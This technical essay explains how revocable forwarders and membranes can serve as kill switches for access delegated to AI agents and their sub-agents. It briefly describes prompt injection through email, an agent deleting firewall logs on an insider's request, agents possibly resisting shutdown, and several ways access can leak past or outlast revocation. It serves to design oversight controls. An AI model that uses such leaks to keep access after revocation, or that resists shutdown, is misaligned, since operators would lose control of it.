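# Revocable Forwarders as Kill Switches for Authority Delegated to AI Agents

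## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority and take it back?

A revocable forwarder is a small program that sits between a resource and someone who has access to it. It relays requests until whoever controls the off switch turns it off. After that, the access no longer works, even for others who received it second-hand. The idea goes back to 1974, when the computer scientist David Redell described it, and it has a new use now that companies let AI agents act on their systems. An operator who gives an agent access to a code repository, a mailbox or a payment system may want to revoke that access quickly. Whether a forwarder can serve as the kill switch depends on what the operator originally handed over and where the access has since been passed on.

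An AI agent consists of a model, usually a large language model, and the software that lets the model act: tools, data sources, a memory and a planning routine. This is roughly the definition in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The model only produces text. The software treats some of that text as a request to run a tool, runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model. Agents are designed to work without continuous supervision, and some start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of a task.

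An agent's power therefore lies in what its tools can reach. According to the guide, the privileges an organisation assigns to agents "directly determine the level of risk". In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an agent can write anywhere in the file system so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. The access controls have not failed, because the agent's permissions covered both actions.

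In a less sinister case, an operator wants to fix a bug in her company's software, so she gives a coding agent access to a repository service, the server that stores the source code. The agent starts two sub-agents, one to review the existing code and one to write the fix, and passes its access to both. An hour later the operator sees something she dislikes and wants to revoke the access, but three programs now have it, including two she didn't give it to.

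### Permission and authority

A permission is a program's direct access to something, while authority is everything the program can bring about, directly or through other programs. This form of the distinction comes from Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003), which illustrates it with a password file. One program has permission to read the file and sends copies of the text to a second program that doesn't. The second program therefore has authority to read the file without having permission. Authority depends both on which programs have direct access to what and on how the intermediate programs behave.

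The coding agent's authority can extend well beyond its permissions. Suppose the repository service starts a build whenever new code arrives, and the build can write to the company's live website. The coding agent then has authority over the website even though it only has permission to submit code. This difference between permission and authority also limits what a ban on delegation could achieve. Even if the operator somehow prevented the coding agent from passing on its access, the agent could still carry out any request its sub-agents sent.

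So a list of permissions does not tell the operator how much she has given away. Miller, in his dissertation *Robust Composition* (2006), sorts the possible answers by whether they are safe to rely on and whether anyone can compute them. Current permissions are trivial to look up and unsafe, because they miss the indirect routes. The authority that a program will eventually have (EA) is the right quantity, but computing it is intractable, since it depends on what arbitrary programs will do. That leaves overestimates. A crude one follows every arrow in the graph of permissions and counts whatever it can reach (TA, for topology). A tighter one also uses the known behaviour of some of the programs on the route (BA, for behaviour). They nest:

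EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

If the website lies outside TA or BA, the agent cannot affect it. If it lies inside, the answer is only "maybe".

This matters a good deal for agents built on language models because their behaviour is hard to predict. It is prudent to assume that such an agent may do anything its access allows. Tighter limits then have to come from the programs around it, such as forwarders, which can be short enough for a person to read and understand.

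### Working under a user's account

Most programs get their power from the account they run under. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper uses "authority" more loosely than *Paradigm Regained* does, for any ability to access a resource. When a Unix program opens a file by name, it presents no credential, and the system allows or refuses the request after checking the account. The paper compares this to a door that has no key and opens by itself for the right person.

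Miller and Shapiro show the alternative with two Unix commands that have the same result. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names. `cp` must then open the files itself, and because the user might name any file, it needs all of the user's access to the file system. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files first and passes only those to `cat`. On ordinary systems `cat` still runs with the user's full authority, but it doesn't need that authority for this job.

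Like `cp`, a coding agent that runs in a developer's account can reach her mail, her passwords and the other projects on her disk, as well as the repository. Agents often combine several such sources of access. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the software security company Semgrep, describes a client program connected to a file server, a database, an email server and a command shell. The model can use every tool from every server, so a malicious instruction hidden in an email can cause it to run a shell command, an attack known as prompt injection.

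*AgentCap* (2026) tests an authorization system that grants agents narrower authority than they would have under ambient authority. For a task that needed four capabilities, the system issued only those four, while ambient authority granted all eight, and every legitimate action still went through. In a separate prompt-injection scenario, the system blocked all three malicious calls, while ambient authority allowed them. These results show that a narrow grant need not interfere with legitimate work, but the scenarios are small and were built to isolate one mechanism at a time, so they provide little evidence of how often real attacks would succeed.

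Ambient authority is also awkward to take back. Miller and colleagues point out that systems that keep a list of permitted accounts for each resource do not, in practice, distinguish between programs running under the same account. If the operator removes the developer's account from the repository's list, she locks out the developer along with the agent. Giving the agent a separate account would help, but if its sub-agents share that account, she still cannot cut off just one of them.

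### Holding only what someone handed over

In the opposite arrangement, a program gets no power from its surroundings and can act only on things to which it holds a reference. The same reference identifies the thing, carries permission to use it and provides the means of doing so. An unforgeable reference of this kind is called a capability. In an object-capability system, programs act only by sending messages along the references they hold.

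Miller and Shapiro write that, to be secure, such a system must prevent programs from forging references, accessing another program's private state, and sharing global variables, among other things. C++ fails to meet these requirements because a programmer can turn any number into a pointer, and Java fails because its global variables let two parts of a program communicate without holding references to each other.

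Within these rules, a program can come to hold a reference in only four ways, which Miller sets out:

- Initial conditions: the program already held the reference when the story began. The operator's own access to the repository service is of this kind.
- Creation, or "parenthood": a program that creates something holds, at that moment, the only reference to it. When the coding agent starts a sub-agent, nobody else can yet send that sub-agent a message.
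- Endowment: the creator supplies a reference at birth. The coding agent can start the reviewing sub-agent with access to the repository already in place.
- Introduction: a program that holds references to two others sends one of them a message containing a reference to the other. The coding agent could introduce the reviewer to the fixer this way, halfway through the job.

Two groups of programs with no reference between them therefore cannot become connected on their own, because only a program that already reaches both could introduce them, and none exists. If a single program connects the groups, everything that passes between them depends on that program. An operator can keep the repository away from an untrusted program without forbidding anything, by making sure that no chain of references leads from the repository's users to that program. Miller and Shapiro restrict the claim to communication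 through the system's official routes, excluding covert channels such as signals hidden in the timing of events.

A bridge between two sub-agents is easy to miss. Even if the coding agent never introduces them, both can write to the repository, and each can leave text there for the other. In 1984 W. E. Boebert argued that access could spread the same way. He claimed that capability systems cannot contain access, because one program can write a capability into shared memory and another can read it out. Miller and colleagues accept this argument for systems in which a capability is only a string of bits, but reject it for systems that keep references separate from ordinary data, as nearly all capability systems do.

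AI agents often hold their authority as text that they can copy. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, agents identify themselves to services with secret keys or tokens. These are strings, so a sub-agent that can see its token can write it into a code comment. One remedy is to hide the token from the agent, which the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls credential separation. An intermediary holds the credentials, checks each request against what the operator granted, and carries out the operation itself. If the agent has no other way to reach the service, it then holds something much closer to a capability than to a password.

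### Passing it on, and passing on less

Delegation means passing some or all of one's authority to another program or agent, and attenuation means passing on only part of it. The reviewing sub-agent only needs to read code, so the coding agent could give it a reference that allows reading but not writing.

Semgrep sketches a protocol that agents might use to do this, though it is a proposal and not common practice. An agent receives a capability to read and list the reports of one quarter, valid until one o'clock. Before calling a sub-agent, it restricts the capability to reading a single file and moves the expiry half an hour earlier. The sub-agent can narrow the capability further but cannot widen it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, similarly recommends that each capability name the resource, the permitted operation, limits on its parameters,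 an expiry date, any approval it requires and whether the holder may pass it on.

When agents skip this step, a subtask inherits more authority than it needs and keeps it for too long. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which presents another authorization system for agents, calls this "delegation without attenuation" and identifies it as the root cause of many failures. Narrowing the grant reduces what the operator may later have to take back. An expiry time also helps if she can wait for it, but neither measure lets her end the access at the moment she chooses.

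### Stopping the process and withdrawing the authority

People use "kill switch" for two different controls. An operator can shut down the program in which the agent runs, or she can withdraw the agent's authority over a particular resource. In the second case, the program may keep running but can no longer affect that resource.

Stopping the process does not guarantee that the authority ends. Suppose the coding agent has set up a nightly job on the repository service that merges new code into the main version. The operator kills the agent and both sub-agents in the afternoon. At two in the morning, the service runs the job with the credential the agent left there, and the merge succeeds. Withdrawing authority also does not stop the process. Suppose a second team has given the same coding agent access to a documentation server. The operator revokes the agent's access to the repository, but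 the agent continues editing documentation because its access to that server is still valid.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in general terms that revoking an agent's authority and stopping its processes are separate controls. They call the original grant from which a chain of authority descends a root. A process can stay active under one root after another root has become inactive, and a stored credential or timed job may still be able to act when all processes are idle. These cases are constructed rather than drawn from incidents, but one possible case in each direction is enough to show that neither control implies the other.

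*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) uses "revocation" only for ending an agent's active session, and "deprovisioning" for permanently removing its identity and entitlements. An operator who has only ended the session but believes she has removed the agent's identity and entitlements may leave it a way to regain access.

The main argument for revoking an agent's authority, rather than only stopping its process, is that it may have sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a contractual "legal kill switch", takes up two worries from the legal scholar Noam Kolt: an agent may resist a shutdown, and stopping it may require a separate intervention on each of its sub-agents. Under the proposal, revoking the agent's grant invalidates every credential derived from it, so the operator need not depend wholly on the agent's cooperation. Resistance is a weaker argument for revocation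 than it seems, because an operator who controls the computer can also end a process without the agent's cooperation. The argument from sub-agents is stronger, because to stop their processes the operator must find them all, on machines that may belong to other companies. She can instead withdraw their authority at the repository, wherever they run, but this works only if the repository service refuses the derived credentials. The proposal also lets the operator narrow the agent's scope when a full stop would be expensive.

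None of this is settled practice. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, still lists how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys among its open questions.

A plain capability gives full access with no conditions and no end date. Miller and colleagues concede that once a program holds one, nobody else can remove it, not even the creator of the resource it gives access to. The operator therefore has to prepare for revocation before she grants access. She keeps the direct reference to the repository service and gives the coding agent a reference to a forwarder.

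## How does a revocable forwarder work?

The problem of taking back delegated access is older than AI agents. In *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, Redell (1974) expected the public to buy computing from shared "computer utilities", much as people buy electricity. Users would rent programs and data to one another. When their trust in one another changed, for example because an employee left a company or a renter fell behind on the bill, the owner would want to take back access that the renter might already have sublet.

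Capabilities are difficult to revoke because anyone who holds one can copy it and pass on the copy. Suppose the owner gives a renter a capability to read and write a file, and later decides he should only read it. She can send him a read-only capability, but she has to assume he keeps the old one too. Redell concluded that under such a system nobody can take back a privilege after granting it.

The owner can't rely on searching the renter's memory and weakening every copy she finds, because his programs may move copies while she searches, and some copies may have gone to people whose memory she can't access. If the system instead forbade copying certain capabilities, the renter couldn't give such a capability to any program he wanted to run on the file, because programs pass capabilities to one another by copying them.

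Redell preferred indirection, in which the owner keeps her capability and hands out something that points to it. She can store a copy of the capability in a small piece of memory, which Redell calls a link segment, and give the renter an "indirect" capability for that segment. Whenever the renter uses the indirect capability, the operating system exercises the capability stored in the segment without showing it to him. Every copy he makes of the indirect capability leads to the same segment, so the owner can disable them all by destroying the segment.

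Granting access this way takes five steps, and a mistake in one of them can make a segment point to itself, which sends the operating system into an endless loop. Redell therefore proposed "generalized sealing", which builds the indirection into the operating system. The system seals a capability in a box that has its own identifier. A copy in the renter's memory contains little more than this identifier, while the privileges are stored in a central table with one entry per box. When the owner changes the entry, every copy loses the privileges without anyone having to find the copies. This design existed only on paper in 1974, but Miller and colleagues report that a system called CAP-III later implemented Redell's method of revocation.

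The forwarder that programmers use today is simpler than sealing. Miller and Shapiro call it a slightly simplified version of Redell's caretaker pattern. A caretaker is an ordinary program that holds the capability and uses it on request. Redell himself, however, treated the caretaker as an "escape hatch" that most protection systems already had, and he saw several drawbacks. Calling a program for every access takes much more computation than reading memory directly. The renter also expects a capability for a file but receives one for a program, which he has to use differently. And a caretaker doesn't solve the problem until someone decides when it should refuse requests.

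The delay from the forwarder's extra check matters less for AI agents than for the programs Redell had in mind, which read memory constantly. A coding agent already waits for a language model before each request and then contacts the repository over a network, so one more check adds little time.

### The forwarder and its revoker

The program below puts into plain pseudocode what Miller and Shapiro wrote in E, a programming language that follows the object-capability rules.

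```
make_revocable(target):                     # target: the real repository service
    link = target                           # one variable, shared by both objects

    forwarder: on any message (operation, arguments)
        if link is empty: refuse            # switched off
        answer = link.operation(arguments)  # switched on: relay the request
        return answer                       # and hand back the result

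    revoker: on the message "revoke"
        link = empty                        # no line of the program refills it

    return forwarder, revoker               # the caller receives both
```

In the repository example, it runs like this:

1. The operator runs `agent_repo, off_switch = make_revocable(repo)`. She now has three references: `repo` is the repository service itself, `agent_repo` is the forwarder and `off_switch` is the revoker.
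2. She starts the coding agent with `agent_repo` and keeps the other two references. The agent passes `agent_repo` on to the reviewer and the fixer.
3. The reviewer sends `agent_repo` the message `read("login.py")`. The forwarder finds `repo` in `link`, sends it the same message and returns the text of the file.
4. An hour later, the operator sends `revoke` to `off_switch`, which empties `link`.
5. The fixer tries to write to `login.py`. The forwarder finds `link` empty and refuses. The coding agent and the reviewer would get the same refusal because all three hold the same forwarder. The operator's own `repo` still works.

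The forwarder relays any message, so it doesn't need a list of the repository's operations. This removes one of Redell's objections, since the agents can use `agent_repo` exactly as they would `repo`.

The pattern depends on the rule that one program can't read another's private state, because an agent that could look inside the forwarder would find `repo` there. The repository must also never return a direct reference to itself. The forwarder can't recall a request it has already relayed.

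To cut off two agents separately, the operator runs `make_revocable` twice and gives each agent its own forwarder. Redell pointed out that a single forwarder that told its callers apart would have to reimplement the system's own access control.

An operator has to choose between shared and separate forwarders before granting any access. Redell's sealed capabilities required a similar early decision, and he recommended making access revocable whenever there was any doubt about the recipient. He expected anything less than complete trust to change, since it often rests on incomplete knowledge. By this reasoning, an operator should use a forwarder for every AI agent.

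### What the agent still holds

After the operator uses the off switch, the fixer still has its reference to `agent_repo` and can still send messages through it. Miller and colleagues accept that the fixer's capability has become useless rather than been revoked. The fixer only ever had permission to send messages to the forwarder, not to use the repository, and it still has that permission. It has lost its authority over the repository, which it had only because the forwarder relayed its messages.

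Chander, Mitchell and Dean (2001) wrote in *A State-Transition Model of Trust Management and Access Control* that with unforgeable references "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Miller and Shapiro reply that an analysis of permissions alone can't detect what a forwarder does. Miller and colleagues trace the disagreement to a picture of capabilities as keys. People can copy keys and give them to anyone, but a door can't hold keys or pass on requests, so nobody can put a forwarder between a key and its door. They agree that the claim is true if capabilities work like keys, but it is false in an object-capability system, where a resource can be a program that holds references of its own.

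If an AI agent holds the repository's password as text, the operator can cut off its access by changing the password, but she can't insert a forwarder behind a password that the agent already has.

Forwarders make lists of who can access an object less useful. In 1984 Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro point out that the list would omit anyone who reaches the object through a forwarder. For the repository, it would include the operator and the forwarder but none of the three agents. To know whom the switch will cut off, the operator has to keep her own record of who received each forwarder.

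Another complaint is that the paper compares capabilities and access lists unfairly. On a cryptography mailing list in 2015, Jerry Leichter objected that Miller and colleagues defend capabilities with a "neat extension" to the model, without considering that supporters of access lists could extend theirs too. Bill Frantz replied that the paper uses no extensions to the object-capability model.

Frantz is right about the program above, which contains only two objects, a shared variable, and messages. But Leichter has a point about fairness. Redell found that most protection systems of his day allowed caretakers, and Miller and Shapiro themselves describe how to build one on Unix, where access depends on user accounts. One process reads requests from a socket (a channel between programs) and carries them out with its own user's permissions. An operator can therefore build a forwarder without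 an object-capability system, but she then needs another way to stop the agent from bypassing it.

### What Capsicum lacks

On some systems, such as FreeBSD, a forwarder would be a new feature. FreeBSD (2025) describes Capsicum, the operating system's framework for confining programs, as a hybrid of capabilities and Unix. Programs use file descriptors, the numbers that a Unix process uses to access its open files and network connections, much as they would use capabilities. In *Capsicum revocable (proxy) file descriptors*, dos Santos Oliveira (2025) told FreeBSD's developers that the standard way of revoking a capability isn't quite possible there, and asked how they would design a revocable descriptor.

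A file descriptor can lead to a pipe, and the program at the other end could act as a forwarder. But Miller and colleagues noted in 2003 that a pipe delivers data only in sequence, while the holder of an ordinary file can jump to any position in it. In the 2025 discussion, Gleb Popov suggested giving the untrusted program a temporary file and copying the result to its destination afterwards. dos Santos Oliveira answered that this was already a proxy, but an inefficient one, and that it wouldn't work for sockets.

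Dos Santos Oliveira proposed two new functions instead. `revokfd_create` takes an open descriptor and returns a revoker and a proxy that forwards every call to the original descriptor. Calling `revokfd_revoke` on the revoker switches off the proxy. David Chisnall (2025) thought a single descriptor with a built-in delete command would be moderately easy to make. Dos Santos Oliveira preferred two descriptors, so that a program could pass the proxy around and keep the revoker.

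Chisnall's main concern was mutual distrust, since whoever can revoke a descriptor has power over the program that relies on it. Someone could start a high-privilege program, wait until it has checked its output descriptor, and then close the descriptor. He wanted programs to at least be able to check whether a descriptor was revocable.

### Kinds of switch

The revoker in the program above works in one direction. If the operator sends `revoke` a second time, it empties a variable that is already empty. Suppose a programmer replaces it with a toggle, a single button that turns access off if it is on and on if it is off. If access was on at the start, then after n presses it is

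off if n is odd, and on if n is even.

In an emergency, the operator may not know n. She might press the button, see her screen freeze, and press again, or she and a colleague might see the same alarm and each press once. Software can make the same mistake, since programs often resend a network message when no confirmation arrives. In each case, the repeat restores the fixer's access while the operator believes it is off.

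Separate commands for "off" and "on" avoid this problem because repeating "off" changes nothing. But turning a forwarder back on restores access for everyone who holds a copy, including any program the fixer passed it to without the operator's knowledge. With a one-way revoker, the operator has to create a new forwarder to restore access, and she can choose who receives it.

Redell thought an owner might still want a reversible switch, perhaps for debugging, because she could withdraw access temporarily without having to distribute capabilities again. She would have to lock the renter's copy, though, because in his design the renter could otherwise restore the privileges himself. Sandhu and Suri designed a capability architecture that allows both temporary and permanent revocation.

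An operator can have both temporary pauses and permanent revocation by adding a `paused` flag alongside the one-way revoker. The forwarder's test becomes `if link is empty or paused: refuse`. A "resume" command clears `paused`, but it doesn't restore access she has revoked, because `link` is still empty.

Since the revoker is a separate reference, the operator can also give it to someone without access to the repository. A monitoring program that holds only `off_switch` could end the agents' access but not read or change any code. Redell considered a similar arrangement in which a collection agency may cut off renters who don't pay, and the owner may later take that power away from the agency. He dropped this feature from his final design, partly to save resources. With forwarders, the operator can make the monitor's power revocable without new machinery by running `make_revocable(off_switch)`,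 giving the monitor the resulting forwarder and keeping the new revoker.

A forwarder can also switch itself off at a deadline by checking the clock before it relays each request. Redell imagined a rental service that would end access when the contract ran out and guarantee the renter access until then. An operator shouldn't give an AI agent that guarantee, because she may need to revoke its access before the deadline.

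Access can also last for just one task. In Redell's design, a program that calls another can mark some of the capabilities it passes as loans. The system seals these, keeps a copy of each and revokes them when the called program returns. The coding agent could lend the reviewer its access this way for a single review.

A forwarder with a counter ends access after a fixed number of requests, so the fixer could merge its code only once. *HCAP* (2018), a capability system for internet-connected devices, also controls the order in which a program uses its permissions. Each capability carries a small state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. When a program uses a permission, the machine moves to a new state and the existing capability becomes invalid.

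The operator can also withdraw part of the access. Miller and Shapiro mention forwarders that let only certain messages through. If the forwarder and the revoker share a list of permitted operations, P, the operator can shorten it later. Redell's revoke operation does the equivalent for privileges. The owner supplies a set M of privileges to keep, and the system replaces P with

P ∩ M,

the privileges that appear in both. If P is {read, write, merge} and M is {read}, the fixer can continue to read but can't write or merge. Repeating the command is harmless, since (P ∩ M) ∩ M = P ∩ M, and no choice of M can add a privilege. Full revocation is the case in which M is empty.

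dos Santos Oliveira gives an example that combines a narrow grant with a revocable one. A program that shows a file dialog opens a file for the Firefox browser and creates a proxy descriptor for it. Before passing the proxy to Firefox, it uses an existing Capsicum function to forbid some operations, including mapping the file into the browser's memory. When the user wants to shut down the dialog program, it revokes the proxy.

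### Invalidating the object itself

Revoking a forwarder cuts off one route to the repository and leaves the repository unchanged. The alternative is to change the object so that existing capabilities no longer match it. In one version that Redell describes, the owner gives the object a new identifier and receives a new capability for it. All the earlier capabilities still carry the old identifier, so they fail.

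KeyKOS and its redesign EROS, two operating systems based on capabilities, use version numbers to revoke capabilities. *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* explains that EROS programs can reach objects only through capabilities enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system. Shapiro (2004) writes that most types of capability carry a version number called the allocation count. The object has a count too, and a capability is valid only if the two match. The system raises the object's count to invalidate every capability previously issued for it.

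If the operator did this to the repository, she would cut off the three agents along with the developers, the build server and every other user. She would then have to give new references to everyone she wanted to keep. Redell also objected that only an owner can use such a method. To cut off just the reviewer, the coding agent would need ownership of the repository, which would also let it cut off everyone else.

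EROS can therefore use forwarders as well. Heiser (2002) describes a monitor that inserts forwarding objects when capabilities pass between programs, and revokes them when the security policy changes. He notes that he had no data on the overhead. According to Miller and colleagues, KeyKOS and EROS reduce the overhead by caching where a chain of forwarders leads, so most requests don't have to follow it step by step.

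Invalidating the object has one clear advantage in an emergency, because the agent may have obtained a direct reference to the repository without the operator's knowledge. Switching off the forwarder leaves that reference working, but raising the repository's version number disables it.

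## How can a direct reference leak past the forwarder?

The forwarder checks every message on its way to the repository, but it returns the repository's answer unchanged. If the answer is the text of `login.py`, this is usually harmless. Suppose, though, that the repository service represents each branch (a separate line of changes to the code) as an object, and that the fixer asks for one:

```
branch = agent_repo.get_branch("main")    # the forwarder relays this
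branch.write("login.py", new_text)        # goes straight to the branch

off_switch.revoke()                       # the operator revokes access

agent_repo.get_branch("main")             # refused
branch.write("login.py", other_text)      # still works
```

After the first line, the fixer holds a direct reference to the branch. The fixer's writes no longer pass through the forwarder, so emptying `link` doesn't stop them.

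The repository must therefore not hand out any object through which the holder could change the code. It isn't enough for the repository never to return a reference to itself, the condition Miller and Shapiro set for their caretaker in a footnote.

### Returned objects, callbacks and errors

Ordinary programming habits cause many of these leaks. Programmers often make a method return the object it belongs to, so that callers can chain requests, as in `repo.open("main").write(text).save()`. In *Proxies*, which proposes a JavaScript feature for building general-purpose forwarders (called proxies), Van Cutsem and Miller (2010) point out that such a method can give the caller the unprotected target. The forwarder and the target are separate objects, so when the target's code returns "this object", it returns the target, and the forwarder passes that reference to the caller.

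A read-only forwarder has the same weakness. Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, describe a target that answers a `read` message with a reference to itself. The reader can then use that reference to write to the target.

A leaked object can also look like plain data. Van Cutsem's *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps* describes a shared log that stores its messages in a list and whose `read` method returns the list itself. A program that should only read the log can delete every message by setting the list's length to zero. If an operator put a forwarder in front of this log, the program could hold on to the list and keep emptying it after she revoked access. Van Cutsem fixes the log by returning a copy of the list. A copy wouldn't help with the branch, because the fixer's job is to change the real one.

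References can also leak through a callback, a function that one program gives to another to call later. The fixer might send `agent_repo.on_push(notify)` so that the repository calls `notify` whenever someone adds code. The forwarder relays `notify` unchanged. When new code arrives, the repository calls `notify(branch)`, which gives the fixer a direct reference to the branch. These calls continue after revocation because the repository still holds `notify`. An operator who checked only the answers to the fixer's requests would miss this route. She could also miss error objects, which may contain a reference to whatever a program was working on when it failed.

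She could try to write a forwarder that handles each repository method correctly. But she would have to know what every method returns, and update the forwarder whenever the service changed.

### Wrapping everything that crosses

A membrane solves this problem by wrapping every reference that passes through it in its own forwarder, with one revoker for all of them. The operator starts with a single wrapped object, and the membrane adds forwarders as the agents use it, so she doesn't need to list the repository's branches in advance.

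The membrane has to wrap what the agents send as well as what they receive. Murray's *Analysing Object-Capability Security* explains why, using two objects, Alice and Bob, on opposite sides of a membrane. If Bob obtained a direct reference to Alice, he could use it to send her a direct reference to himself. The repository likewise sends a direct reference to itself when it calls an unwrapped `notify`.

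The pseudocode below follows Van Cutsem and Miller's JavaScript version and adds two tables they recommend. The function `cross` handles anything about to move from one side to the other.

```
make_membrane(target):
    switch = on                             # shared by every wrapper
    wrapper_of, original_of = empty tables

    cross(x):
        if x is plain data: return x        # text and numbers pass unchanged
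        if x is in original_of:             # x is a wrapper going home
            return original_of[x]
        if x is not in wrapper_of:          # x is crossing for the first time
            make a wrapper for x and record the pair in both tables
        return wrapper_of[x]

    a wrapper for x: on any message (operation, arguments)
        if switch is off: refuse
        answer = x.operation(cross(each argument))
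        return cross(answer)                # error objects cross the same way

    revoker: on the message "revoke"
        switch = off

    return cross(target), revoker
```

The operator runs `agent_repo, off_switch = make_membrane(repo)` and gives `agent_repo` to the coding agent, which passes it to the fixer. The table lists the fixer's calls and one call by the repository. `main_w` and `fix_w` are the wrappers of two branches, and `notify_w` is the wrapper of the fixer's callback.

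| Call | Before revocation | After revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixer: `agent_repo.get_branch("main")` | The fixer receives `main_w` | Refused |
| Fixer: `main_w.write("login.py", text)` | The write succeeds | Refused |
| Fixer: `agent_repo.on_push(notify)` | The repository stores `notify_w` | Refused |
| Repository: `notify_w(main)` | The fixer receives `main_w` again | Refused |
| Fixer: `agent_repo.merge(fix_w, main_w)` | The repository receives its own two branches and merges them | Refused |

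The switch also stops the repository from calling the fixer, so the repository's programmers should expect an error from `notify_w` and make sure the error doesn't interrupt other work.

### A working implementation

Cap'n Proto, a system that lets programs call objects in other programs, includes ready-made membranes. In *Object capabilities and disposal when trying to log out users from a server*, Diago (2020) asked the Cap'n Proto mailing list how to end users' access to a service without stopping the server. Kenton Varda, who created Cap'n Proto, recommended a membrane. A programmer supplies a policy object whose `onRevoked` method returns a promise (a placeholder for an event that hasn't happened yet). The membrane revokes access when the event occurs, in this case when the server logs everyone out. The policy can also block or redirect individual calls. If it lets a call proceed, Cap'n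 Proto wraps all capabilities in the parameters and the result in the same membrane.

The Haskell version has an even simpler interface. According to its documentation on Hackage, Haskell's package library, `makeRevocable` takes a capability and returns a wrapped capability and a command to revoke it. After revocation, method calls that cross the membrane in either direction return errors. The operator would use it much as she used `make_revocable` in the repository example, but revocation would also cover the branches.

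According to Van Cutsem, Mozilla also uses membranes in Firefox to separate websites from the browser's privileged code, and Salesforce uses them to isolate and observe parts of its user interface. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) describe another membrane in Google's Caja, a system for running untrusted JavaScript safely. Not every membrane is meant as an off switch. According to its description, the JavaScript package *observable membrane* lets programmers control access to a group of objects, watch what other code does with them and distort how they appear. An operator should check that such a package lets her revoke access before relying on it.

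### Unwrapping on the way home

When the fixer asks for a merge, it sends `fix_w` and `main_w`, but the repository needs the real branches, so the membrane removes the wrappers. Yang (2013) notes that unwrapping skips the security checks and is acceptable only because the objects receiving the unwrapped reference belong to the same domain as the original. The repository gains nothing from a direct reference to its own branch. But if the membrane treated another agent as if it were on the repository's side and unwrapped `main_w` on the way to it, that agent would have a direct reference to the branch.

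Unwrapping can also let a connection made through the membrane outlast revocation. Suppose the fixer sends `agent_repo.mirror(fix_w, main_w)`, which tells the repository to copy all future changes from one branch to the other. Because the membrane unwraps both arguments, the repository stores direct references to the branches. When the operator turns off the membrane, the fixer can't send further commands, but the copying continues because it doesn't go through the membrane. According to comments in Cap'n Proto's source code, someone with access through a membrane can create lasting connections in this way. Its designers accept this because programs commonly need to recognise a capability they handed out when it comes back to them. An operator can't have both that recognition and a membrane that cuts off every such connection, so after she revokes access she has to look for remaining connections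 inside the repository.

### What wrapping costs

The two tables in the pseudocode preserve object identity, so a program can check whether two references lead to the same object. Without them, the membrane would create a new wrapper each time the main branch crossed it. The fixer would receive one wrapper from `get_branch` and a different one from `notify`, and if it compared them, it would conclude that they were different branches. If the fixer later asked the repository to stop calling `notify`, the repository would receive a new wrapper for that callback, find no match in its list and keep calling the old one. A wrapper sent back to the repository would also be wrapped again instead of unwrapped.

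The tables can waste memory by keeping objects that no program uses any more. Van Cutsem and Miller therefore recommend weak maps, which let the system discard unused entries. JavaScript lacked them in 2010 but has since added them.

Even with the tables, `repo` and `agent_repo` are different objects, so they will be unequal when the operator, who holds both, compares them. Van Cutsem and Miller did not let proxies change the result of an equality test, partly because comparing two references should never give a program access to either object.

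Van Cutsem and Miller compared the speed of ordinary objects with that of proxies that only forwarded each operation. Reading a property took 0.39 microseconds on an ordinary object and 0.73 through a proxy. A function call rose from 0.47 to 0.61 microseconds. Listing an object's properties slowed the most, from 1.58 to 4.0 microseconds. These are averages over 100 runs on an unoptimised prototype from 2010, so the ratios are weak evidence about current browsers. They also leave out the time a membrane spends looking up and creating wrappers. Even if a membrane took a hundred times as long as these proxies, the delay per operation would be well under a millisecond.

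A more serious drawback is that membranes are hard to get right. In the 2010 design, a program could perform twelve kinds of operation on a proxy, such as reading a property, deleting one or listing them all. If the programmer forgets to check the switch in any one of the twelve, the membrane leaks. Van Cutsem and Miller solve this by routing all twelve through a single function that contains the check.

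Language rules can also conflict with wrapping. *Trustworthy Proxies* (Van Cutsem and Miller, 2013) notes that an object may have fields that the language guarantees will never change. A membrane has to return a wrapper in place of such a field's real value, which breaks the guarantee. JavaScript developers debated a related case in *Membranes, unmediated access to objects through Object.getPrototypeOf* (2012). In JavaScript, an object can inherit methods from another object, its prototype, and any program can request that prototype. One participant worried that the request would bypass the membrane. Van Cutsem replied that even a simple membrane that always wrapped the prototype would cause an error rather than leak a reference. The participant answered that neither outcome was practical. He was right about everyday programming, but for a kill switch an error is much better than a leak.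 Membranes avoid the conflict by attaching the wrapper to a dummy object.

### Does everything stay wrapped?

A membrane should keep every path across it wrapped. The agents may hold direct references to one another, but they should reach anything on the repository's side only through a wrapper, however many objects they have exchanged.

Stefan and Mitchell turned this into a condition on messages. Let M(i) mean that object i is part of a membrane, and let U(k, i) mean that object k has received an unwrapped message that came by way of i. The condition is that, for all objects i and k,

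M(i) ⇒ ¬U(k, i).

Stefan and Mitchell checked whether a message that has passed through a membrane can arrive unwrapped. They used a program to search all reachable states of a small model and found no case of this, whether the objects acted one at a time or simultaneously.

This is good evidence that the design of the membrane is sound, but weaker evidence about any particular library. The model had a few objects, which couldn't create new ones, and it didn't include the many ways a JavaScript program can inspect an object. It also assumed an object-capability system, in which programs can distinguish a reference from ordinary data.

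### Text passes through unchanged

A membrane wraps references but not plain values such as text. A comment in Van Cutsem and Miller's code explains that plain values "provide irrevocable knowledge", so wrapping them would serve no purpose. Once the reviewer has read `login.py`, no switch can make it lose the text. Miller and Shapiro similarly argue that a program can have any number it can work out, even someone's private key, and conclude that data provides information but not access.

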